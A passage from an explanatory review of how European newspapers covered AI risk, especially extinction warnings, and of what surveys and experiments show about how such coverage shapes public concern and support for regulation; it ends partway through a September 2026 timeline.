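Some evidence suggests that the same events made news across the EU. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Science Communication* (EU Joint Research Centre and European Science-Media Hub, 2024) used software to group the headlines of almost 12,000 articles about AI and science. The articles came from 581 outlets in all 27 member states and were published between January 2023 and February 2024. One group covered warnings from technology experts, including the pause letter and the extinction statement. Reactions from politicians and institutions, including the Bletchley declaration, mostly came later. The report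 suggests that the experts helped prompt the political response.

That study covers central and eastern Europe, Italy and the Nordic countries, which the other studies leave out, but it mostly reports results for all countries together. It mentions a Greek government committee on AI and a Bulgarian language model, BgGPT, but gives no figures for how the Greek or Bulgarian press covered risk.

### Who gives the warnings and who doubts them

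In the Spanish articles, journalists and news outlets made up 28.6% of the voices in the debate on AI risk, governments and regulators 25.6%, businesses 21.5%, academics and experts 15.9%, members of the public 4.6% and non-governmental organisations 3.8%. Business voices peaked in May and government voices in November.

These figures cover all risks together. The coverage included warnings about humanity's future from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called AI potentially the greatest existential risk, and from signatories of the two open statements, such as Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Altman. Most of the people giving these warnings are famous, and few are Spanish.

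Press coverage also included doubters. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, spoke of a "great hype cycle" and recalled earlier panics about radio and the bicycle. Bill Gates took a middle position, saying the risks were real but manageable.

Whether doubters got as much room as the people giving warnings is unknown, because García-Orosa and colleagues quote both sides without counting them. Even equal numbers of quotations wouldn't show equal treatment, since a newspaper could put a warning in the headline and a doubter in the last paragraph, or follow a week of news about an open letter with one sceptical column. A proper count would have to record where in each article the two sides appeared and how much space they got.

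Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, collected 306 items about the EU's AI Act that *El Español*, *El País*, *El Mundo* and *El Diario* published between January 2020 and August 2024. They found that the newspapers represented digital-rights groups and big technology companies unevenly. The articles also seemed to address politicians, experts and interested organisations more than the ordinary users whom the law is meant to protect.

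### The charge that extinction stories serve AI companies

Some people quoted in the Spanish press argued that warnings about extinction help the companies that build AI. In one version of the argument, talk of an unstoppable technology makes citizens feel powerless, so they don't demand rules. *El País* suggested in June 2023 that companies such as OpenAI would rather have politicians discuss a distant apocalypse than laws that could limit their growth now. The philosopher Émile Torres said that attention to AI itself gives the companies "a kind of free pass". *20 Minutos* raised the possibility that Musk had signed the pause letter to gain time for his own AI company.

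García-Orosa and colleagues find the charge plausible. It has some support, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, and a company benefits when people believe its product is extraordinarily powerful. Some researchers at the time dismissed the statement as a publicity exercise, and European news outlets also reported their criticism.

The main reply is that many of the people giving warnings had nothing to sell. Hinton had left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent signatory, is a university researcher. González-Arias and López-García cite a British study in which Marres and colleagues point out that companies denied the risks of nuclear power and genetically modified food, whereas scientists and developers themselves raised the alarm about AI. The developers may still have commercial motives, so this is a stronger defence of Bengio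 than of Altman. The pause letter is also hard to explain as a service to the whole industry, because a pause would have interrupted the leading companies' most valuable work.

Motives can't show whether a warning is true, and people who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. Marc Andreessen, who called believers in AI risk a "cult", is a technology investor, and Clegg worked for a company that develops AI. Max Tegmark, who heads the organisation behind the pause letter, accepted part of the charge, saying that companies gain when people concerned about fairness and people concerned about extinction fight each other, because the quarrel delays regulation.

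Coverage in the Spanish outlets is weak evidence against the claim that extinction stories crowd out other risks in the press. In May 2023, statements about risks to civilisation and humanity were nearly twice as frequent as their average for the year, while statements about risks to individuals, such as lost privacy, stayed at their average of 5.4 per 100 articles. In April both kinds were well above average. Statements about economic risks were somewhat rarer than usual in May but not in November. The evidence is weak because it comes from one country and a few months, all before the warnings of September 2026. Experiments are needed to settle whether such stories distract readers from other risks.

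### What one newspaper can show about a country

González-Arias and López-García conclude that national contexts shape how the press presents AI risk. They suggest, for example, that *Le Figaro* wrote so much about manipulation because of political polarisation in France, and that *Público* wrote so much about copyright because of Portugal's cultural policies. They also mention the local technology industry and each newspaper's editorial line as possible influences. Their data can't separate these explanations because they cover only one newspaper per country, so any difference between countries may reflect the newspapers chosen.

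The choice of newspapers makes this worse. *Le Figaro* is conservative, while the other three lean to the centre-left or have progressive readers. The researchers would have preferred *Le Monde*, but their database didn't include it. French newspapers were divided over AI along political lines before ChatGPT, so the French figures might have been quite different with *Le Monde*. *Le Soir* also can't represent Belgium's Dutch-language press.

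One month is also a small sample. All of *Público*'s percentages for types of risk are multiples of four, which suggests that it had only about 25 risk statements. In that case, its 24% for misappropriation of content was six statements, which could all have come from two or three articles about the *New York Times* lawsuit. If the 25 statements were a random sample of the newspaper's usual coverage, the margin of error would be about 17 points, enough to include the 10% or 11% of the other three newspapers. The gap between *Le Figaro* and *Le Soir* on manipulation (42% against 10%) is too wide to be sampling error, but it could still reflect one busy month of news.

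The anxiety index offers a better test because it includes two newspapers from each country. If national press traditions mattered most, newspapers from the same country should score alike. The two British papers rank first and second, but one French paper ranks fourth and the other is in the last three, and the two German papers are also at least three places apart. The method may partly explain the British result, because headlines that are easy to read score higher, and machine-translated headlines may be clumsier than those written in English.

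The newspapers also share much of their material. González-Arias and López-García found no risk specific to any one of the four countries. *Le Soir* used a report by the news agency AFP, and the article in *El Confidencial* that quoted Tegmark was a translation from *The Wall Street Journal*. When European newspapers print the same American warnings on the same day, national traditions can affect how they present the news but have less influence on which news they print.

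An outlet's politics may explain more of the differences in coverage than its nationality does. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez describe a study of 27 countries in which right-wing media stressed existential risks, while left-wing European media stressed harm to society and to people's legal rights. Researchers could compare the two explanations by using the same categories to code at least a year of coverage from several left-wing and right-wing newspapers in each country. This would be new, as only ten of the 55 studies in Sanguinetti's review compare countries or regions, and 23 cover only English-language media.

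The existing results on press coverage also do not match the differences in public opinion very well. British newspapers have the most anxious headlines, and Britons are among the Europeans most negative about AI. But *Le Monde* is among the calmest of the ten newspapers, although the French are pessimistic. Spaniards remain unusually favourable to AI, although threats to civilisation were the most common kind of risk in Spanish press coverage.

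## Experiments on how messages about AI risk change opinion

Headlines about an AI catastrophe lead people to rate one as somewhat more possible, but don't seem to make them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Only experiments can establish such effects, because if Britons who read frightening articles are more worried than other Britons, the articles may have worried them, or worried people may look for such articles. Assigning the articles at random rules out the second explanation. However, most participants in the experiments on catastrophe were American, and they answered questions in the same session as the reading.

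### The objection that extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay disputing the editorial, quotes its claim that only talk of "actual risks" is constructive. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* the same year that people should focus on the real harm AI does rather than "end-of-humanity hype".

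The reasoning is that attention is limited. A reader who starts to worry about extinction may worry less about sexist hiring software. An editor may run a story about extinction instead of one about that software, and a parliamentary committee may spend its only hearing of the month on superintelligence. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether such narratives distract readers from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used paid participants from the survey company Prolific. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

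| | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Whether AI could cause each outcome |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the UK and 1,500 in the US | How likely each outcome is, and how large its impact would be |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | All three |

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

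Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures. For likelihood, they judged whether an outcome would happen within ten years, and for impact, how significant it would be if it did. For capability, they judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that the capability question mixed different judgements, so they added the other two measures.

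### What the headlines changed

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on people's ratings.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
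| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if the headlines had none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies and adjusted the p-values upwards, because a few of that many tests would fall below 0.05 by chance.

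The extinction headlines had a modest effect, a rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest staying where they were. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms also rose, though only one of these rises was clearly larger than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

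The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the question and found a small rise. The p-value for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, at least among Americans.

Half of the participants in Study 2 were in the UK, and none in Study 3 were, so the headlines might have distracted Britons but not Americans. If the British accounted for the whole fall, their average rating must have dropped by more than 0.8 points, at least twice as much as any other change in the table, so chance seems more likely. The article doesn't report British results separately, but the data are public, and splitting them by country would show whether only the British ratings fell.

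Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers about existential risks and about immediate risks formed two distinct groups. In the German and British samples used to develop the ATAI scale, people who thought AI would destroy humankind also tended to expect job losses. These findings are compatible, since people can tell two dangers apart and still rate both as high if they dislike AI.

### How far the result answers the objection

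The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make American readers dismiss present harms. They don't show what happens in newsrooms or parliaments, where editors have limited space and ministers have limited time, so they have to choose which dangers to address. Survey participants can give every danger the highest rating.

For the same reason, ratings can miss a change in an individual's priorities. A reader might rate biased software as just as serious a risk as before and still give all her donations to a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Questions that force people to choose would be more likely to detect this. The first two studies did ask participants to rank risks, but the article's conclusion rests on the ratings. Hoes summarizes the finding with suitable care in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic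 Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than future catastrophes, and more likely to cause them within ten years, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. These ratings support a narrower claim than Gilardi's statement in the same press release that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. People can think a house fire much less likely than a cold and still worry about it more. The ten-year limit also lowers the likelihood ratings of people who expect a catastrophe later, such as in 2050.

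The equal impact ratings are odd if people took the question literally, because extinction would also end everyone's job. Perhaps many participants rated both near the top of a scale that stops at ten, or found human extinction too remote to rate seriously.

### Which messages people say would make them act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would be most likely to get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans from five commercial online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. Unlike Seismic's earlier survey, this test included no Europeans.

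The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and compared them using maximum difference scaling. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, and so saw each message about three times. A message scores zero if people pick it as the most compelling and the least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children were also highly effective, followed by those about weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

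These scores are relative, like YouGov's ranking of threats to human survival. Someone whom all 18 messages would persuade to sign a petition still has to name a worst one each time. The test therefore suggests that other messages move Americans more than those about extinction do, but it doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to move people.

Messages about AI-designed weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, a harm that already exists, so the result doesn't show that people ignore catastrophic risk in general. Perhaps people find it easier to picture a terrorist with a virus than a machine that escapes control. The researchers suggest that concern about global security may also have raised the scores for weapons.

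As campaigners for AI regulation, Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the result. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects, so the test supports a strategy they favoured beforehand. They also wrote the messages. With three per theme, one weak message can pull a theme's average down sharply. This happened with mental health, where the average would have been about zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". However, the researchers take extinction risk seriously and had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail.

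They explain the failure by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

Some evidence also casts doubt on how much concern about jobs would mobilise people. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes an experiment by Andreas Raff of the University of Vienna and colleagues. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour, and others read that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement were less willing to engage politically with AI and trusted democratic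 institutions less. A message about lost jobs could therefore outperform 17 others in a test and still leave people less inclined to act than a message about new jobs would.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

These two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain why warnings about extinction seem to work in one and not in the other. The first measured what people believe about AI, and the second measured what they think would make them act.

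The results of both studies could hold for the same person. Suppose a bus driver in Ohio reads five headlines about extinction and raises her rating of AI's capability to cause it from 2 to 3 out of 5, while her rating for job losses stays at 4. When a campaigner later shows her four messages, she picks the one about jobs as most likely to make her sign a petition, because her own job is at stake and she can imagine her representative acting on it.

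Both studies found that Americans respond more to present or personal harms than to extinction. The results would conflict if extinction headlines had left people's beliefs about AI unchanged but extinction messages had done best in the petition test, or if the headlines had greatly reduced concern about jobs but messages about jobs had still done best in the test.

Fear might also raise belief in a danger without raising support for a remedy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message raised perceived risk the most. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on convincing people that it could work than on frightening them.

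### Choosing between rules for AI

Researchers can also randomise the policy instead of the news. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in Germany and the UK. It used a conjoint design, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals whose features a computer combines at random. The proposals differed in three ways:

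- **Purpose:** to protect people's safety against harm from AI, or to strengthen innovation in AI.
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before comparing the pairs in each area, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI there. The computer mixes the features at random, so proposals for safety are no more likely than others to come from governments or to be international, and if people choose them more often, it must be because of safety.

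Across the seven countries, people chose 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. The gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, and half of those proposals had to lose. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* = 56%

so *p* is about 60%, well below the 80% who chose careful regulation in the 2026 Eurobarometer. The lower figure here partly reflects weak preferences in China and India, while those in the UK and Germany were among the strongest. But the experiment was also fairer to innovation, which it presented as something good that regulation could promote. Even so, safety won in Europe.

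The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Germans and Britons preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones. Across the seven countries, people preferred governments to firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace.

The experiment also shows that people hold some of these preferences lightly. They chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position affected their choices almost as much as its purpose did. This doesn't bias the comparison, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many people chose quickly.

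People who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly, whereas left-right ideology made little difference. The researchers did not vary how risky people thought AI was, so another factor, such as a general liking for caution, could explain both views. The finding therefore doesn't show that frightening articles would increase support for strict rules. The result on ideology differs from the earlier analysis of support for EU rules, in which political alignment mattered a great deal. This experiment measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the role of government, which don't capture attitudes to the EU.

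### Experiments with news stories in the Netherlands and Germany

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) is the only experiment on extinction covered here that included people from continental Europe, and it is the weakest. Georgiadis showed real news articles and videos about extinction risk to 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing this material. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

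The study had no control group. Participants gave a number, watched a video about extinction and then answered the same question again, so they could guess what result the researcher hoped for. Georgiadis worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks. The study also reports that awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, meaning that they mentioned AI or ranked it higher in a list of possible causes of extinction. This measure ignores participants who moved AI down the list, so it would have shown some increase even if people had changed their answers at random. The direction of the result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's, but the size is unreliable.

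German experiments on less dramatic topics have better designs. For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) adapted real articles into two versions, one about progress and one about risk. The first experiment used a story from *Medical Tribune* about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The 862 participants trusted AI more after reading the progress version. In the second, 868 people read a story from the newspaper *taz* about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. The progress version improved their opinion of the chatbot only indirectly, by making them less afraid.

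The effects were modest. Every participant read either good or bad news, so the difference could mean that good news raised trust, bad news lowered it, or both.

In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 working-age Germans an invented newspaper article about robots that work beside people in factories. Each version was either positive or negative and focused on safety, jobs or workers' autonomy. For example, the positive safety version predicted 30% fewer serious injuries, and the negative one predicted 30% more.

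Readers noticed the difference in framing, which explained about 38% of the variation in how they judged the article, for instance as frightening or reassuring, but only about 5% of the variation in how they judged the robots. On a scale from 0 to 100%, they rated the value of such robots at an average of 60.0% after a positive article and 56.8% after a negative one. Articles that would be at opposite ends of the scale in a content analysis therefore left readers with almost the same opinion of the robots.

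Accurate information can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed Americans and Germans, most of whom thought that digital technology and automation threatened employment overall. Participants who received research findings on the likely effects became less concerned. How their views on government policy changed depended on their earlier beliefs about the future of work, and some groups moved in opposite directions. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide opposite changes in different groups, and this may also be true in studies of extinction headlines.

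In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025), 658 Dutch people read one of five articles about generative AI and disinformation, or an article on another subject. Readers of the negative articles trusted journalism less, but were no less certain than before about what was true. The researchers had expected alarming articles to make people unsure what was true, and so to send them back to professional journalism. Newspapers that warn about deepfakes in the hope of gaining trust may therefore lose some, although the size of the loss is uncertain because only about 110 people read each article.

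### Limits of a single reading

Nearly all these studies measured opinion immediately after people saw one text. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of longer studies, not specific to AI, which concluded that the effects of news frames outlast the first exposure. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half of a 0.28-point rise remained a month later, it would be hard to detect in an opinion poll. Repeated exposure could strengthen the effect, or a reassuring article the next day could cancel it.

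By February 2024, most participants, including those in the control groups, had probably already seen warnings about extinction from AI, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five additional headlines. The first warnings people saw may have had a larger effect. An experiment today would have even more trouble finding people who hadn't heard the warnings of September 2026.

Paid participants don't always read carefully. In the seven-country experiment, 40% of Germans and 38% of Britons failed an attention check, though excluding them changed the results little. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions. This would have removed about three-quarters of their participants, so they relaxed the rule to five blocks. Brauner and colleagues paid between €0.75 and €1.25 for a survey that typically took 17 minutes,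 or about €2.70 to €4.50 an hour. Inattention usually makes effects look smaller, since a text can't influence someone who skips it. But people also skip most of the news, so an experiment in which everyone read attentively would overstate the effect of newspapers.

The choice of countries is the hardest limitation to work around. Most of the continental participants come from Germany and the Netherlands, where the experiments mainly concern trust, factory robots and work. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) included Italians in an experiment with 11,418 people on why AI has not become a polarising issue, but it was about the economy. None of these experiments tested extinction headlines in France, Spain or Poland, where opinion of AI ranges from gloomy to enthusiastic. The same five headlines might alarm a French reader who already distrusts AI and leave a Spanish reader unmoved. The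 reverse could also happen if the French reader is already too worried for the headlines to add much.

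## Whether news coverage and public concern move together

European newspapers published far more about AI after ChatGPT's release, and people in Britain, where polls have been repeated most often, have become more worried about it. But the timing of the two increases matches poorly. British attitudes hardly changed in 2023 during months of news about the risk of human extinction from AI. They worsened sharply between August 2024 and June 2026, before AI company staff issued warnings in September 2026. News coverage may have contributed to that change, as may fear of losing work.

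Without running experiments, researchers can compare people with different news habits or countries with different press coverage, or they can track coverage and opinion over time. Comparisons at a single date show only whether coverage and worry go together, while tracking both over time can also show which changed first.

### Comparing people with different news habits

Suppose that half of 1,000 people worry about AI, and that articles about it have no effect on anyone. Worried people are more interested in the subject, so 40% of them read about it every week, compared with 20% of the others. That makes 300 regular readers, of whom 200 (67%) are worried. Among the remaining 700 people, 300 (43%) are worried. A survey would find that worry is 24 points more common among regular readers than among the rest, entirely because worry leads people to read more (reverse causation).

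Other traits can produce the same pattern. A left-leaning Briton may read *The Guardian* for its politics and distrust technology companies for the same reasons. Researchers can adjust for politics, age and education if they asked about them, but no such adjustment removes reverse causation. Interviewing the same people twice helps more. Researchers can then estimate

worry at interview 2 = *a* + *b* × news use at interview 1 + *c* × worry at interview 1

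If *b* is positive, people who followed more AI news became more worried than others who had started out equally worried. Swapping news and worry in the equation tests whether worried people go on to follow more AI news. Either result can mislead if something else, such as a new job at a company that is automating, makes a person both follow more news and worry more.

European evidence on whether news coverage and public concern move together is thin, and it concerns familiarity with AI more than news reading. In many of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be excited about it. If hearing about AI mainly frightened people, one would expect the opposite. But people who are already enthusiastic seek out AI news, and people also hear about AI from colleagues and films. Researchers who asked only about newspapers might attribute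 to them a fear of robots that respondents got from films.

In January 2023 the German research centre CAIS compared about 100 people who had used ChatGPT with about 640 who hadn't yet heard of it. The users rejected statements about its possible risks far more often. Experience may have reassured them, but people who used ChatGPT that early were probably already keen on technology. The others rated it after reading a description ChatGPT had written of itself, which is a weak basis for an opinion. The margin of error for the 100 users is almost 10 percentage points.

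### Comparing countries

The AI anxiety index, which scores how far headlines present AI as independent of people, covers two newspapers in each of four European countries. This table shows it alongside the two large polls from 2025.

| Country | Average place of its newspapers among ten (1 = most anxious) | Net effect of AI on society (YouGov) | More concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
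| UK | 1.5 | −23 | 39% |
| France | 6.25 | −13 | 35% |
| Germany | 6.75 | −5 | 29% |
| Spain | 8.25 | +20 | 39% |

The four countries rank in the same order by how anxious their newspaper headlines are and by how anxious YouGov's respondents are. This perfect rank correlation is weak evidence that the two go together, because four countries can be in only 24 orders, and two unrelated rankings would match about once in 24 tries. With Pew's figures instead of YouGov's, the correlation falls to about 0.15. With only the national newspapers, the correlation with YouGov's figures falls to 0.35. In the full newspaper ranking, France comes before Germany only because *Ouest France* ranks one place above *Münchner Merkur*.

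The amount of coverage matches public opinion less well. *An Alien in the Newsroom* reports that *The Guardian* published more AI headlines than the other European newspapers in the study. The two Spanish newspapers came next, followed by the two German ones, and the French were in the bottom half of the ten. Yet Spaniards were the most favourable to AI in YouGov's poll, and the French were the second most negative of the four. The press can be measured by counting headlines, averaging both of a country's newspapers or using only the national ones. Comparing these three measures with two polls gives six chances to find a match, so a single perfect match could be luck.

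The headlines date from June 2022 to May 2023, about two years before the polls. Even with closer dates and more countries, it would be unclear whether headlines influence public opinion, because editors in a pessimistic country may write gloomy headlines to suit their readers.

The public is also more pessimistic about AI than the press. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in the ten newspapers before and after ChatGPT's release, but in autumn 2023 YouGov found that 35% of Britons were pessimistic about AI's impact and only 16% optimistic. Public opinion evidently doesn't just follow the average tone of coverage. Bad news may affect people more than good news, or they may dislike what journalists consider good news. *An Alien in the Newsroom* cites a survey of over 5,000 people by Sartori and Bocca in which even supposedly utopian ideas about AI, such as immortality, aroused a lot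 of concern.

### What a repeated question can detect

A large news event can quickly change how people answer questions about the causes of human extinction. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults about those causes. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the share picking nuclear war rose by 18 points within weeks. Support for government plans to prepare for nuclear war also rose, by eight points. The change was specific to nuclear war and came straight after the invasion, so it is hard to explain by a gradual shift in the national mood.

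Covid-19 had a much weaker effect, although it dominated the news for far longer. The share of Britons picking a pandemic was 27% in 2016 and 30% in January 2022, which is within the margin of error. But YouGov found that support for contingency plans against pandemics rose 11 points to 84%. Living through a pandemic seems to have persuaded people that the government should prepare for the next one, but not that it would kill everyone. This roughly fits agenda-setting theory, in which heavy coverage can make a subject seem more important without changing what people believe about it.

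The same two questions give the longest British series on AI:

| Date | Picked robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction | Wanted government plans for threats from robots or AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 27% |
| Early 2022 | 7% | 43% |
| Mid-2023 | 17% | 64% |

Between early 2022 and mid-2023, AI was the only possible cause of extinction on YouGov's list that more people picked, so people had not simply become more pessimistic in general. The 10-point rise was about five times the margin of error for a change between two samples of this size. But over the same period, the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten.

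Demand for government plans was already growing by about 3 points a year from 2016, before ChatGPT existed, and then grew by about 20 points in 15 months. Growth clearly accelerated, but it is hard to tell why, because those 15 months included ChatGPT's release, the pause letter, the extinction statement and many people's first conversation with a chatbot.

### Whether the extinction warnings of 2023 made a difference

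German article counts help to date the surge in coverage. MeMo:KI, the German project that also analysed the press before ChatGPT, tracked 34 large print and online outlets. Its monthly counts appear in bpb's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a chart from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education:

| Period | Articles about AI per month |
|---|---|
| 2020 (average) | 108 |
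| 2021 (average) | 122 |
| 2022 (average) | 113 |
| January 2023 | 365 |
| February 2023 | 552 |
| March 2023 | 500 |
| April 2023 | 576 |
| May 2023 | 674 |

More than three-quarters of the increase in articles between 2022 and May 2023 had happened by February, before the pause letter. In April, just after the letter, the count was only 4% higher than in February. If British coverage followed a similar path, ChatGPT and the excitement about it contributed at least as much to the growth in concern by mid-2023 as warnings about extinction did. The counts don't reflect the articles' content, so a few widely read warnings could still have had a large effect.

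A second set of British questions is a better test of whether the warnings affected public concern. YouGov asked them in May 2023 and again in the week of the Bletchley summit. The extinction statement and another round of front-page stories about the end of humanity appeared between the two polls, but none of the answers changed much. The share whose first thought about AI was the risk to human survival went from 17% to 18%.

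This is the clearest European case of heavy coverage without a change in opinion, but it doesn't show that coverage never matters. People who were going to be alarmed may already have been alarmed by May, after months of AI news. The questions were also fairly general, and one about the likelihood of extinction might have detected a change.

Germany could provide the best evidence, because CAIS's *MeMo:KI* measured news coverage and public opinion together. Its monthly survey of the German population included questions on what people think AI can do and where they would welcome it. With both series, researchers could check whether worry rose in the month after coverage did or in the month before. They would need to compare monthly changes rather than totals, because any two series that grew in 2023 will appear related.

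The pandemic offers another test, because it drove AI out of the German regional press for reasons unrelated to AI, while national newspapers kept up their coverage. If readers of regional newspapers had become less worried in 2020 than readers of national ones, that would be strong evidence that coverage affects concern. However, the project received its first funding only in January 2020, according to DIID, a research institute in Düsseldorf, so it had little time to measure opinion before coverage fell. Its last grant ended in March 2024, two and a half years before the warnings of September 2026.

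Other German surveys are harder to use. The Centre for AI Risks & Impacts surveyed 2,500 adults in April 2023, just after the pause letter, to find out how the changing debate was affecting opinion. bidt's *Little trust in the state when it comes to AI regulation* describes the results, but a single survey can't measure change. In surveys by the industry association Bitkom, the share of Germans who feared that machines would take control away from people fell from 46% in 2020 to 35% in a later survey. This shows at least that fear of AI can decline while the technology improves.

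### Official British surveys

The British government's survey of attitudes to data and AI is well timed for studying 2023, with one round before ChatGPT's release and another after the extinction statement. CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI (PADAI) Tracker Survey* reports online interviews with 4,320 adults in June and July 2022 and 4,225 in August 2023. Say's article *Survey shows mixed public attitudes towards data and AI* reports that the public had become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The rounds were 13 months apart, which is too long to tell which event was responsible.

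The next round seems to show the opposite, but the published figures aren't comparable:

| Expected impact of AI on society | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 14% | 43% |
| Negative | 25% | 33% |
| Neutral | 58% | 20% |

UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* gives the 2023 figures, and its *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* gives the later ones. The analysts probably grouped the points of a rating scale differently in the two years. It is hard to believe that almost 40% of the country gave up a neutral view within about a year, especially as the positive and negative shares both rose. Someone who gave AI six out of ten could be counted as neutral in one report and positive in the next without changing their mind. A researcher with the original ratings could group both years the same way to find the actual trend.

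The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a more useful series because it uses random samples and repeats the same question. ONS (2026) reports that 26% of adults in Great Britain saw more risks than benefits in AI in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The 13-point rise since August 2024 is too large to be due to chance in a survey of 3,510 people. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally also grew, from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026.

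Some of this growth came from people making up their minds. The share who answered "don't know" to the question on risks and benefits fell from 10% to 5% after August 2024. That accounts for at most 5 of the 13 points, so some people who had seen equal risks and benefits, or more benefits, must have become more negative. The ONS also changed the definition of AI it shows respondents, adding self-driving vehicles and describing AI as a technology that can work "independently". This could have made some people more cautious, but it probably doesn't account for the full 13 points.

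### September 2026

The ONS figures mean that worry was already growing in Britain when the warnings began. Clubic gives most of the dates that establish the order of events:

- **Late July:** More than 1,200 employees of the large American AI laboratories sign a letter asking for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems.
- **8 September:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in protest at AI development that he considers out of control.
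- **13 to 15 September:** Public First interviews people in six countries for Politico.
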